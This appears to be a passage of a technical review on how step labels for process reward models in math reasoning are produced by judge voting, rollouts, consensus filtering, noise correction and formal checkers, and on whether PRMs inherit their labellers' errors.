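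A judge can also give different verdicts on the same step from one run to the next, and the usual remedy is voting. In *AURORA* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2025), the judge, again Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, checks each solution several times under each of three prompts. The prompts differ in the worked example they include and in whether they make the judge reread the question. *AURORA* takes the majority verdict for each prompt and averages the three to get the step's label, so a step that passes under two of the three prompts gets 0.67.

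Voting among answers to the same prompt reduces random variation, and averaging across prompts is meant to offset the bias of any one prompt. In Tan and colleagues' tests, combining the three verdicts into a single yes or no brought little improvement, while keeping the average gave more accurate labels. Disagreement between prompts therefore seems to help identify doubtful steps.

AURORA also differs from Zhang and colleagues' procedure in other ways. The judge is given the reference answer. It labels every step, including those after the first error, because reinforcement learning may need a reward for each one. The PRM is given the reference answer in half of its training examples. The PRM averaged 74.3% on ProcessBench, but Tan and colleagues don't specify in their main comparison whether it had the reference answers during the test, which would have made the task easier.

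### Repeated checks without a known answer

Rollout labelling only works on problems with known answers. A judge model can label steps without them, and Rahman and colleagues tested how well this works. They took 8,000 problems, sampled eight solutions to each from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and used Qwen3-32B as the judge to check the solutions. In their best method, the judge checks each solution 16 times, and they give each step the majority verdict. They then pick one of the 16 written checks that matches the majority on every step and use it as a training example. About 63,000 of the 64,000 solutions yielded a usable example.

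They also tried voting on whole solutions, having the judge criticise and revise its own check, and showing it the known answer. Each method produced a training set for a 14-billion-parameter PRM, with these results on ProcessBench:

| How the judge produced the labels | Average balanced F1 of the PRM |
|---|---|
| One check | 63.9% |
| One check, then self-criticism and revision | 65.8% |
| Known answer shown | 66.4% |
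| 16 checks, vote on the whole solution | 66.6% |
| 16 checks, vote on the whole solution, then revision | 66.9% |
| 16 checks, vote on each step | 67.5% |

Rahman and colleagues emphasise that voting over 16 checks without the known answer scored higher than labelling with it. They argue that the answer distracts the judge, which then approves flawed steps when the final answer is right and faults sound steps when it is wrong. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and their own results are evidence against it. The method with the known answer does not appear to include voting, so it should be compared with a single check without the answer. Showing the answer raised that score from 63.9% to 66.4%, and voting raised it slightly more. The table has no row for 16 checks with the answer shown, which might have scored higher still.

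The researchers also labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the judge's labels. A single check by the judge matched their labels on 76% of steps, and the majority of 16 checks matched on 89%. If each check had an independent 24% chance of error, a majority of 16 would be wrong on only about 1% of steps. Some of the remaining 11% disagreement may come from the researchers' own mistakes, but much of it is probably on steps that the judge gets wrong nearly every time, which more votes can't correct.

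Voting on each step helped even when the judge was no larger than the PRM. With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as both the judge and the PRM's base model, voting raised the average from 61.8% to 65.1%.

### Using the judge's probabilities

The method in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, called uPRM, needs neither known answers nor written verdicts. It puts a plus or minus sign after each step and reads off the probability that a language model assigns to that sign. To score the hypothesis that step j contains the first error, it marks the earlier steps with a plus and step j with a minus, then calculates

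S(j) = ln p⁻(j) + ln p⁺(1) + … + ln p⁺(j − 1)

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities of a plus and a minus after a given step. For the hypothesis that there is no error, every step gets a plus.

Suppose a solution has three steps, and the probabilities of a plus are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7. The probability that the first error is at step 1 is 0.1. For step 2 it is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, and for step 3 it is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3 ≈ 0.11. The remaining 0.25 is the probability that the solution is sound. The first error is therefore most likely to be at step 2.

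uPRM scores several solutions together in one prompt, each with a proposed error position, so that the earlier ones serve as examples for the later ones. Training rewards the PRM for proposing positions that make the whole batch probable. This can go wrong when every solution in the batch has the same proposed position, because the model picks up the pattern and gives that position a high probability regardless of where the errors are. uPRM adds a correction for this and a term that discourages the PRM from settling on one answer too early.

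uPRM was trained on the solutions in PRM800K without the human labels, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct both for scoring and as the starting point for the PRM. Its average balanced F1 on ProcessBench was 48.4%, compared with 37.2% when the original Qwen model scored each solution separately. The gain was largest on olympiad problems.

That baseline is a weak way to use the model because the judge can't write anything before giving its verdict. Rahman and colleagues report that the same Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct averaged 52.2% on ProcessBench as a critic, without PRM training. Efficiency is a stronger argument for uPRM. Training took about 5.5 hours on eight H200 graphics processors, compared with 4.25 hours for a PRM trained on human labels for the same data, and the finished PRM needs only one pass over a solution.

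### Rollout, judge-written and human labels compared

Zhang and colleagues made the most direct comparison of rollout, judge-written and human labels. They trained PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and tested them on ProcessBench. The rollout and judge-written labels covered the same 860,000 solutions. The human labels came from PRM800K, which supplied 264,000 examples after the researchers removed overlap with the test set.

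| Labels | Examples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 860,000 | 74.0% | 47.3% | 19.4% | 19.8% | 40.1% |
| Judge-written | 860,000 | 60.9% | 49.5% | 39.4% | 36.1% | 46.5% |
| Human | 264,000 | 68.2% | 62.6% | 50.7% | 44.3% | 56.5% |

The labels explain the difference between the rollout and judge-written rows, since everything else was the same. Rollout labels did better on grade-school problems and far worse on olympiad problems. This fits the arithmetic above, because a model that often fails on hard problems will fail to reach the right answer from many correct steps, and those steps will be labelled wrong. The PRM trained on rollout labels accepted only 41.3% of the sound OlympiadBench solutions, while the one trained on judge-written labels accepted 97.1%.

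The human row is harder to interpret. PRM800K has different solutions, all to MATH problems, and its creators chose convincing wrong ones for labelling, which may teach a PRM more than a random sample would. Its labellers also stopped at the first error, as ProcessBench's did, so the training and test labels follow similar conventions. Human labels are probably better than these judge-written ones, since they gave better results with less than a third of the data, but the ten-point gap can't all be attributed to label quality.

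The result for judge-written labels also comes from a single 2024 judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. In the same paper, that model had an average balanced F1 of 61.2% when tested directly on ProcessBench, while OpenAI's o1-mini had 87.9%. A judge as accurate as o1-mini would presumably have produced much better labels, though Zhang and colleagues didn't try it. How far a PRM learns its labeller's mistakes is a separate question.

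On best-of-8 the order was reversed. Rollout labels gave 65.9% accuracy, judge-written labels 65.3% and human labels 64.9%, all below majority voting at 66.2%. The gaps are small, but the order makes sense because best-of-N counts correct answers and rollout labels measure the chance of reaching one. A developer who chose labels by best-of-N alone would have picked the ones that did worst on ProcessBench.

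### Consensus filtering

Rollouts and judges tend to fail for different reasons, so agreement between them is some evidence that a label is right. Zhang and colleagues used this to clean their data, in a procedure they call consensus filtering:

1. Sample six to eight solutions per problem from models of different sizes.
2. Write eight completions from each step. The first step with no successes is the first error according to the rollouts. If every step has at least one success, the solution counts as sound.
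3. Have the judge read the same solution and name the first error, or report that there is none.
4. Keep the solution if the two results match exactly, and discard it otherwise.
5. Train on the hard labels of the solutions that remain.

About 40% of the 860,000 solutions remained. The PRM trained on these solutions did much better on ProcessBench than the one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as the one trained on all the judge-written labels. In a set of three million solutions, half remained.

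Zhang and colleagues don't break down the discarded solutions, but an example shows how so many could fail. Suppose a solution to a hard problem first goes wrong at step 4, and the completing model reaches the right answer 20% of the time from each of the three correct steps and 10% of the time from the wrong one. The rollouts pass all three correct steps with probability 0.83³, or 58%, and fail the wrong one with probability 43%, so they locate the error only 25% of the time. If the judge independently finds it 60% of the time, both are right in 15% of cases. A sound solution to an easy problem will nearly always pass both checks.

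The remaining data therefore probably contains too many easy problems and sound solutions, and too few errors that are hard to locate. ProcessBench lost about 30% of its solutions in a similar way when human experts couldn't agree. Losing solutions from a training set has a different effect, because it removes examples the PRM might have learned from.

Filtering does more harm with solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. If completions from that step usually succeed, the rollouts don't reveal the error. The filter then discards the solution if the judge detects the error, because the two methods disagree. If the judge misses it, the methods agree and the solution enters the training set with a wrong label.

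This did less damage than one might expect. Zhang and colleagues' final 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained on the 1.5 million solutions left after filtering, found the first error in 56.0% of the Omni-MATH solutions with right answers but flawed reasoning, compared with 28.2% for the PRM trained on human labels. The filtered data must have contained enough clearly labelled errors elsewhere for the PRM to recognise similar ones in these solutions.

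The final PRM's average balanced F1 was 73.5%, far above any row in the table. The smaller filtered set only matched the judge-written labels, at around 46.5%, so filtering alone does not explain the whole gain. Most of the later improvement probably came from using over four times as many filtered solutions, or from a different mix of problems.

### Noise-aware training

Discarding over half the data is wasteful if some of the labels could be corrected. In January 2026, Xie and colleagues proposed a two-stage method for correcting them, which they tested on 128,000 solutions with about a million steps.

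The first stage deals with completions that repair a mistake. For every completion that reaches the right answer, a judge checks whether a later step explicitly corrects or retracts the step being labelled. If so, the completion no longer counts as a success for that step. This is easier than ordinary labelling by a judge, because the judge only has to detect a correction that the completing model has already written.

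With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge, agreement with human labels rose from 61.0–66.5% to 66.7–69.3%. The improvement was largest for completions from general-purpose models. But this check would miss completions that get past a wrong step without mentioning it, as in the face-mask problem, where the answer was right despite a nonsensical step.

The second stage lets the PRM revise its own training labels. After a first round of training, the PRM scores every step again. If its score r differs from the current label y by more than a threshold δ, the score replaces the label:

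new label = r if |r − y| > δ, otherwise y

Suppose a correct step is labelled 0 because all eight completions failed. If the PRM was trained on many similar steps labelled 1, it may score this one at 0.85. With the threshold δ at 0.3, the label becomes 0.85, and the PRM is retrained on the revised data. Xie and colleagues did this three times, lowering δ from 0.3 to 0.2 and then 0.1.

Average balanced F1 on ProcessBench rose from 30.4% with plain rollout labels to 44.3% after the first stage and 57.4% after the second. (The accuracies printed beside the 44.3% imply about 47%.) One example solution treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The PRM trained on plain rollout labels scored that step 88.9 out of 100, and the fully corrected one scored it 35.8.

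The reported gain of 27 percentage points is over a weak baseline. Zhang and colleagues' PRM reached 40.1% with rollout labels alone, though it used nearly seven times as many solutions. Xie and colleagues also list MATH-500, which other researchers use as a test set, among the sources of their training problems, so their results on MATH may be somewhat inflated. Even so, Xie and colleagues' 57.4% is about what Zhang and colleagues got from human labels, and they reached it without new human step labels.

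The second stage is riskier. It relies on the first stage leaving little noise, so that a strong disagreement between the PRM and a label more likely means that the label is wrong. But in the PRM800K test, about three in ten of the corrected labels still disagreed with the human ones. The method can fix scattered mistakes, because the PRM learns the general pattern from the other labels. But if the completing model consistently recovers from a certain kind of error without comment, the PRM will learn to score that error as correct, so its scores will match the labels and no label will change.

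## Whether a model trained on LLM-written labels inherits the labeller's errors

A label written by a language model records the model's verdict on a step, and that verdict can be wrong. A PRM trained on such labels may therefore inherit the labeller's errors. How many it inherits depends more on whether the errors follow a pattern than on how often the labeller makes them.

### Random and consistent mistakes

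Take a group of steps that look alike to the network, and let q be the share of them that the labeller passes. If the PRM gives every step in the group the score r, its average cross-entropy loss is

−( q · ln r + (1 − q) · ln(1 − r) )

This is lowest at r = q. Given enough data, training therefore pushes the score towards the probability that the labeller passes the step.

Random mistakes leave the verdict intact. Suppose the labeller gets each label wrong with probability e, whatever the step, and that steps of some kind are correct with probability p. The score then tends towards

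r = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

If the labeller flips labels at random at a rate e of 20%, steps that are always correct score 0.8, steps that are always wrong score 0.2, and steps that are correct half the time score 0.5. For any e below 50%, each score stays on the same side of 0.5 as it would without errors, and the ranking of steps doesn't change. But the scores move closer to 0.5, which matters if they are multiplied. Ten correct steps at 0.8 each give a product of 0.11.

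By contrast, the PRM learns the labeller's consistent mistakes. Suppose some solutions divide both sides of an equation by x without ruling out x = 0, and the labeller misses this error nine times in ten. The loss is then lowest when the PRM scores such steps at 0.9, and more data of the same kind only brings its scores closer to 0.9. Voting makes the scores less accurate, because a majority of 16 checks will miss the error almost every time, which raises the score to nearly 1. Tan and colleagues vary the prompt to offset the judge's biases, but the same model answers every prompt, so a gap in its mathematical knowledge would probably remain after averaging.

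A labeller's overall accuracy doesn't show whether a PRM trained on its labels will inherit its errors. Two labellers could each miss 2,000 of 10,000 wrong steps. If the first one's misses are spread evenly across all kinds of error, its PRM will score wrong steps at about 0.2 and catch them all. But if the second one misses every error of one kind and no others, its PRM will pass all 2,000.

A PRM can be more lenient than its labeller. Suppose a labeller passes 95% of correct steps and, at random, 60% of wrong ones. The PRM learns to score wrong steps at 0.6, so with a threshold of 0.5 it passes all of them, although the labeller caught 40%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would reject the wrong steps and still pass the correct ones, which score 0.95. But no threshold can separate the division by x error from correct steps if the labeller passes both equally often.

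All this assumes plenty of data. In practice even random mistakes can do damage, as Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, found by flipping human labels in PRM800K at random. They varied the chance of flipping each label and the share of solutions affected, then tested whether the resulting models could tell right solutions from wrong ones on grade-school problems. The discriminative PRM was highly sensitive to the flips, and the generative PRM was more robust. (The paper's introduction names the discriminative ORM as the sensitive model, but the analysis itself names the PRM.)

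One likely reason is that Lee and colleagues scored each solution by its lowest-scoring step. If noise pushes each correct step below the threshold 5% of the time, a sound ten-step solution fails 40% of the time. However, their experiment doesn't test whether a model inherits its labeller's errors, because a language model's mistakes are not random flips.

### A labeller and its student

In the closest published comparison, Zhang and colleagues used ProcessBench to test a labeller, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and a 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on its labels. They also trained the same base model on PRM800K's human labels. Each cell below gives the share of flawed solutions in which the model found the first error, then the share of sound solutions it marked as error-free.

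| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller (72B) | 62.8% / 96.9% | 46.3% / 93.1% | 38.7% / 92.6% | 36.6% / 90.9% |
| Student (7B), judge-written labels | 44.0% / 99.0% | 33.5% / 94.8% | 24.7% / 97.1% | 22.3% / 95.4% |
| Same 7B model, human labels | 53.1% / 95.3% | 48.0% / 90.1% | 35.7% / 87.3% | 29.8% / 86.3% |

The student was more lenient than its labeller on all four sets. On Omni-MATH, the student caught 22.3% of the flawed solutions and passed 95.4% of the sound ones, while the labeller caught 36.6% and passed 90.9%. A lenient labeller and a fixed threshold would explain this, but there are other possible explanations. The labeller has ten times as many parameters and writes an analysis before its verdict, while the student produces a score in a single pass. The labeller may also have been prompted differently for labelling and for testing.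 The labelled solutions all came from Qwen models, while ProcessBench uses solutions from twelve models.

Much of the leniency seems to come from the student's limited ability. The 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on human labels also missed the first error in 70.2% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions, compared with 77.7% for the judge-labelled student. The labeller could account for at most a modest part of the student's misses, and even that is uncertain because the two PRMs trained on different solutions.

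On olympiad problems, the two PRMs differ mainly in how strict they are. On Omni-MATH, the average of the two rates is 58.9% with judge-written labels and 58.1% with human labels. On OlympiadBench, the averages are 60.9% and 61.5%. The PRM trained on judge-written labels has a much lower balanced F1 on both sets because, for a given average, F1 is lower when the two rates are further apart. On MATH, the averages are 64.2% and 69.1%, so the judge-written labels seem to have produced a PRM that is worse on that set as well as more lenient.

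These rates don't show whether the student accepts the same wrong steps as its labeller. If their misses were unrelated, the student would catch about 22% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that the labeller missed, or 14% of all the flawed solutions. If it had copied the labeller's misses, it would catch almost none of the solutions the labeller missed. The published totals are consistent with both possibilities, and Zhang and colleagues don't report the overlap.

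### Unbalanced data as a rival explanation

A PRM could also be lenient because its training data contains too many correct steps. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about PRM800K, where 73.1% of the step labels are positive although only 14.2% of the solutions are correct. People wrote those labels, so a PRM trained on them can't have inherited its leniency from an LLM labeller.

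The imbalance comes from how the steps are labelled. If labelling stops at the first error, a wrong solution whose first error is at step 4 contributes three positive labels and one negative. Any dataset labelled this way will lean towards positive labels, whoever the labeller is.

This affects doubtful steps most. With balanced training labels, a step whose features are twice as common among wrong steps as among correct ones would score 0.33, and the PRM would reject it. With 73.1% positive labels, the same step would score 0.58 and pass. If the features were twenty times as common among wrong steps, the score would be only 0.12 even with 73.1% positive labels, so the PRM would still reject a clear-cut error.

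Agrawal and colleagues write that cross-entropy training amplifies the imbalance, but it seems mostly to reproduce it, since 0.58 is the right probability for a step drawn from that data. This becomes a problem when the PRM scores steps from a population with more errors than the training data, or when passing a wrong step does more harm than rejecting a correct one.

Zhang and colleagues don't give the share of positive labels in their judge-labelled data, so it is unclear how much of the student's leniency comes from imbalance. The two causes also reinforce each other. If a labeller misses 40% of the wrong steps in data like PRM800K and rejects no correct ones, the share of positive labels rises from 73.1% to 84%. But imbalance alone doesn't make a PRM as lenient as that student, because the human-labelled PRM was trained on the imbalanced PRM800K data and was still the strictest of the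 three models on MATH and both olympiad sets.

Balancing the classes, as Xiong and colleagues did, removes the general bias towards passing steps but doesn't correct wrong labels. Agrawal and colleagues instead used contrastive training, which teaches a PRM to rank correct steps above incorrect ones. Without new human labels, their PRM accepted 47.1% of wrong steps on PRMBench, compared with 69.3% for a released Qwen PRM. This supports their view that the training method matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of class imbalance, because they also added harder negative examples and the Qwen PRM apparently learned from different labels.

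### Mistakes that models share

Errors that a labeller overlooks do the most harm when the policy model tends to make them. This would seldom happen if models' mistakes were unrelated. The largest studies of shared mistakes are of language models answering multiple-choice questions, and none of those models is a PRM.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, pairs agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on a second leaderboard, with more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. The random baseline is somewhat too low, because question writers make some wrong answers more tempting than others, and unrelated models could choose the same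 ones.

Choosing a labeller from another company may not help much. In Kim and colleagues' statistical analysis of Helm, being from the same company raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by only about two percentage points. On the other leaderboard, a shared company raised it by about seven points and a shared architecture by about eight. More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. A developer who picks the most accurate labeller available may therefore get fewer mistakes, but other strong models are more likely to share them.

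*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of similarity between models that accounts for their accuracy. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa, but chance agreement is the agreement expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy, and the calculation uses the probabilities the models assign to each option. For example, if two models each put an average probability of 0.8 on the right answer to four-option questions, chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or about 0.65. If the observed agreement is 0.74, the measure is about 0.25.

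Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without access to the correct answers. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after accounting for the accuracy of the models they judged. One judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the labeller in Zhang and colleagues' work. It marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

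This result is worrying for step labels, since Zhang and colleagues had a Qwen model label solutions written by other Qwen models. But checking a written step is different from judging a whole answer from memory, so a labeller that makes the same mistake as the policy model when solving a problem might still detect it when checking the step.

Pandit and colleagues tested prompted judges on individual steps of olympiad proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. It also caught the smallest share of errors in its own solutions. That may be because Gemini's errors were harder to find, rather than because of self-preference, since GPT-5 also missed them most often. Both judges found errors most easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three at solving the problems.

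Their examples also show a pattern in the mistakes of the open model Seed-OSS-36B, which repeatedly accepted claims that lacked full justification. In one proof, Gemini stated a general claim but proved it for only one input. In another, Claude dealt with one branch of a case analysis and ignored the rest. Seed-OSS-36B accepted both steps, and the human annotators rejected both. A PRM trained on such a model's labels would probably learn to accept incomplete arguments, because these omissions are recognisable. However, nobody trained a PRM on these labels, so this is untested.

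### Preference leakage

Training a model on LLM-written text can also distort its evaluation. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that LLM judges favour models trained on text written by the judge itself or a related model. In the study, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each wrote answers to 30,000 prompts. Separate student models were trained on each set of answers, and the same three LLMs then judged the students against each other.

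The leakage score compares how two judges rate the same student. If GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives that student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above the average. The score is the mean of this excess over both judges and their students. With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini but about zero for GPT-4o and Llama, so leakage doesn't occur between every pair.

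Two of the findings suggest that the effect would be small for a discriminative PRM in mathematics. The leakage score dropped from 23.6% to 5.2% when the models supplied preferences between pairs of answers instead of writing the answers. Step labels are more like preferences than written answers, because they contain a verdict and none of the labeller's prose. Mathematical questions also showed the least leakage of any question type.

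Generative PRMs are more exposed because they often train on the labeller's written checks. In Li and colleagues' experiments, much of the leakage came from style and formatting. When another model rewrote the answers to remove the students' style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The experiments didn't include PRMs, but a generative PRM could similarly pick up its labeller's way of writing, and a judge related to the labeller might then overrate its checks. ProcessBench avoids this problem because people wrote its labels.

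### Students that beat their labellers

Several PRMs outperform their labellers, so they do not simply copy them. The best-known case is Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, Zhang and colleagues' final 7-billion-parameter PRM. Its average balanced F1 on ProcessBench was 73.5%, compared with 61.2% for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the language model that judged its training steps. The PRM was also much stricter. On Omni-MATH, it found the first error in 55.2% of the flawed solutions, compared with 36.6% for the labeller, and passed 83.0% of the error-free ones, compared with 90.9%.

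This PRM's training data also drew on the known answers, because consensus filtering kept only the solutions on which the labeller agreed with rollouts, which use those answers. Filtering never changes a label, so the labeller had agreed with every label in the final training set. But filtering can change what the PRM learns by removing many of the labeller's mistakes.

If the labeller passes a certain kind of wrong step 60% of the time, a PRM trained on its unfiltered labels would score that step at 0.6 and pass it. If the completing model recovers from the error only 3% of the time, a check using eight completions would pass the step 22% of the time. The labeller and the completion check would then both pass the step in 13% of cases and both reject it in 31%. Filtering keeps only these cases, and 29% of them have a positive label, so the PRM learns to reject a step that its labeller usually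 passes.

If the completing model instead recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, the rollouts pass that step with probability 57%. The share of positive labels after filtering is about 66%, slightly worse than before. Checking against known answers corrects the labeller's errors only where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong final answer.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from known answers, since the first, smaller filtered set did no better than unfiltered judge-written labels. The final PRM's results show that a student model can overcome its labeller's leniency, but they don't establish exactly how.

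The PRMs also outscored their labeller on the harder olympiad proofs collected by Pandit and colleagues, though all the scores were poor. The labeller's balanced F1 on the first-error task was 16.4%, compared with 32.5% for the 7-billion-parameter PRM and 37.3% for its 72-billion-parameter version. UniversalPRM-7B, which Tan and colleagues trained on labels the same labeller produced with the reference answers in view, scored 26.0%. Part of the gap may come from the test, since Pandit and colleagues tuned the PRMs' thresholds and a prompted judge has no threshold to tune.

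A student model can outperform its labeller even without known answers. Rahman and colleagues trained a PRM built on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on that model's own labels, and it scored nearly ten points higher on ProcessBench than the model did as a prompted critic, even without voting. The labels could not have added new mathematics, so training must have made better use of the ability the model already had. This is consistent with training averaging out the labeller's random mistakes, but it doesn't show whether the PRM inherited the mistakes that the model makes every time.

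Goel and colleagues measured the inheritance of labelling errors more closely than any of the PRM studies, though on ordinary language tasks. They trained larger models (7 to 9 billion parameters) on labels from smaller ones (1 to 3 billion) across 15 tasks. The larger models started at 75.1% accuracy, and their labellers averaged 79.2%. After training on those labels, the larger models reached 82.5%, compared with 86.3% after training on true labels.

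A further comparison used only the test questions that the labeller got wrong but the student trained on true labels got right. The student trained on the labeller's labels answered 71.9% of these correctly, so it inherited at most 28.1% of the errors it was capable of avoiding. Students also improved more on tasks where their mistakes had been less similar to their labellers' before training.

These students were larger than their labellers, but Zhang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter PRM was a tenth the size of its labeller. A small PRM has less prior knowledge to offset wrong labels. Goel and colleagues name process supervision as a setting for future work.

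### Evidence from outside mathematics

Known answers and human step labels are scarcer in most subjects other than mathematics, so developers rely more on language models as labellers. Lee and colleagues compared PRMs and ORMs on a benchmark covering 14 subjects, including law and health, with step labels written by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In their mathematics tests, which used human labels, the discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM. Across the 14 subjects, the two performed about equally, and a generative ORM did best.

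The paper attributes the result to noise in the automatic labels and the difficulty of scoring long solutions. Both explanations are plausible, but the subject, the labeller and the length of the solutions all changed at once, so their effects can't be separated. The outcome reward models also had an advantage because their labels came from the answer key.

The data for their generative models also show signs of noise. A second language model, QwQ-32B, wrote checks of the solutions, and the researchers discarded any check that disagreed with the labels. With human step labels in mathematics, they kept about as many checks for the generative PRM as for the generative ORM (35,666 and 34,286). With Llama's step labels, they kept only 94,156 for the PRM, compared with 171,780 for the ORM. QwQ and Llama evidently often disagreed about individual steps. Either model could have been wrong, and longer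 solutions give them more chances to disagree.

*Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (Hall, Subbiah and colleagues, 2025) trained a PRM to score whether a step relies on stereotypes. GPT-4o-mini labelled 255,000 steps from answers to BBQ, a set of questions designed to reveal social bias. It marked 79% of the steps as unbiased. Three of the researchers labelled 100 steps each. GPT-4o-mini agreed with them on 75% of steps, and they agreed with each other on 88%.

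Hall and colleagues call this substantial agreement, which seems generous. If people also consider about 79% of steps unbiased, two labellers would agree on 67% of steps by chance. Cohen's kappa would then be about 0.25 between the model and people, and 0.64 between two people.

They also compared GPT-4o-mini's labels with labels derived from the BBQ dataset. The PRM trained on GPT-4o-mini's labels was better at reducing disparities between groups when they used it to weight a model's decisions. But BBQ's labels apply only to a whole answer, so the researchers had copied each one to every step, which would mark harmless steps as biased whenever the answer was biased. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether a language model is a better labeller than a person.

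Comparing the ORMs is fairer, because both kinds of label apply to the whole answer. On predictions of whether defendants would reoffend, the ORM trained on GPT-4o-mini's labels did about as well as the PRM. The ORM trained on BBQ's labels increased the disparities.

This study also comes closest to tracing a particular error from the labeller to the model trained on its labels. GPT-4o-mini tended to mark steps as biased for naming a group, even when they only restated the facts of the case. The trained PRM scored a solution that relied on race slightly higher than one that mentioned a racial stereotype but decided on other grounds. Hall and colleagues suspect that the labels caused this.

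The evidence for that is weak. The two solutions scored almost equally, at 0.7443 and 0.7450. The PRM also gave 0.97 to a step that called the defendant's race a neutral factor, and 0.84 to one stating that being African-American does not necessarily indicate a high or low risk. A PRM that had fully inherited the labeller's tendency would have given both steps low scores.

Human labels can also inherit a model's errors if annotators see its answers first. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents using software tools, annotators worked with reference answers written by language models. A separate group relabelled 100 of the agents' runs without the references and matched the original labels on 84.1% of steps, while annotators in the main study had agreed with each other on 89.1%. The references may explain some of the five-point difference, though a new group could have agreed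 less anyway.

### The missing experiment

A direct test of whether PRMs inherit their labellers' errors would change only the labeller. Two language models from different families, with similar accuracy, would label the same solutions under the same prompt. Two copies of one base model would then train on one set of labels each, and the test would compare them on wrong steps that one labeller marked as correct and the other caught. If PRMs inherit errors, each should mark as correct more of the wrong steps that its own labeller missed than the other PRM does.

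A search of arXiv found no study that changes only the labeller's model family. Zhang and colleagues kept the solutions fixed but compared judge-written labels with rollout labels, which measure different things. Xie and colleagues varied the model used for rollouts and report that the resulting labels are highly sensitive to that choice. Their comparison measures how well the labels match human ones, but doesn't show whether PRMs trained on different models' labels make different mistakes.

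## Step labels from formal checkers

People, rollouts and language models can all mislabel a step. A formal checker is a program that tests whether a conclusion follows from given premises under fixed rules of logic, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Solvers such as Z3 search for a counterexample, while proof assistants such as Isabelle and Lean check a proof written in a formal language. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced FoVer, a method that uses Z3 and Isabelle to label training data for PRMs.

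### How a solver checks a step

A conclusion follows from its premises if the premises can't be true while the conclusion is false. To check a step, the solver combines the premises with the negation of the conclusion and looks for a way to make them all true at once. If there is none, the combination is unsatisfiable and the step is correct.

Suppose a problem gives A → B, B → C and A, and asks for a proof of C. A solution starts by deriving B from A → B and A. Since A → B means the same as ¬A ∨ B ("not A, or B"), the solver tests

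(¬A ∨ B) ∧ A ∧ ¬B

A must be true, so the bracket requires B to be true, but the last term requires B to be false. No assignment of truth values satisfies the formula, so the step gets the label "correct".

The solution then derives C from B and A → B, so the solver tests

B ∧ (¬A ∨ B) ∧ ¬C

This is satisfiable because A and B can be true while C is false, so the checker labels the step "incorrect". Yet C does follow from the problem's premises through B → C, which the step didn't cite. A human labeller might have accepted the step despite the wrong citation.

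Z3's rejection here comes with a counterexample. A proof assistant's rejection is weaker evidence against the step, because it shows only that one formal proof failed, and another might succeed. *HERMES* (2025), a system in which a language model sends single steps to Lean while solving a problem, therefore has a third verdict, "verification failure", for inconclusive or ill-formed steps.

### The FoVer data

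FoVer's training set has 40,000 steps, half of them wrong. Z3 labelled 20,000 steps from attempts by Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to solve logic problems already written in symbols. Isabelle labelled the other 20,000, from formal proofs that Qwen 2.5 7B wrote for the answers to grade-school word problems.

Isabelle normally stops at the first error. To get a label for every step, Kamoi and colleagues ran it once per step, each time replacing the proofs of all the other steps with "sorry", a keyword that makes Isabelle accept a claim without proof. Each run takes about three seconds and needs no graphics processor.

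This method assumes that the other steps are right, so it counts a valid deduction from a false claim as correct. It can also miss faults in the structure of a proof. If a proof assumes A halfway through, derives the goal from A and never justifies the assumption, each step passes but the goal remains unproven. Kamoi and colleagues excluded logic problems with such assumptions from their data, and suggest checking the whole solution as well. Formal checkers also accept useless steps. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) counts any command that runs without error as a verified step, even if it does nothing to complete the proof.

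### Results on written solutions

The PRMs got better at judging ordinary written solutions, although their training steps were formal. On ProcessBench, step-level AUROC rose from 75.9% to 85.8% for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 67.4% to 77.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. The baselines were the same models without PRM training, judging each step without writing out any reasoning.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct step scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Random scoring gives 50%. AUROC can't be compared with balanced F1, which depends on a threshold and gives credit only when the PRM gets a whole solution right.

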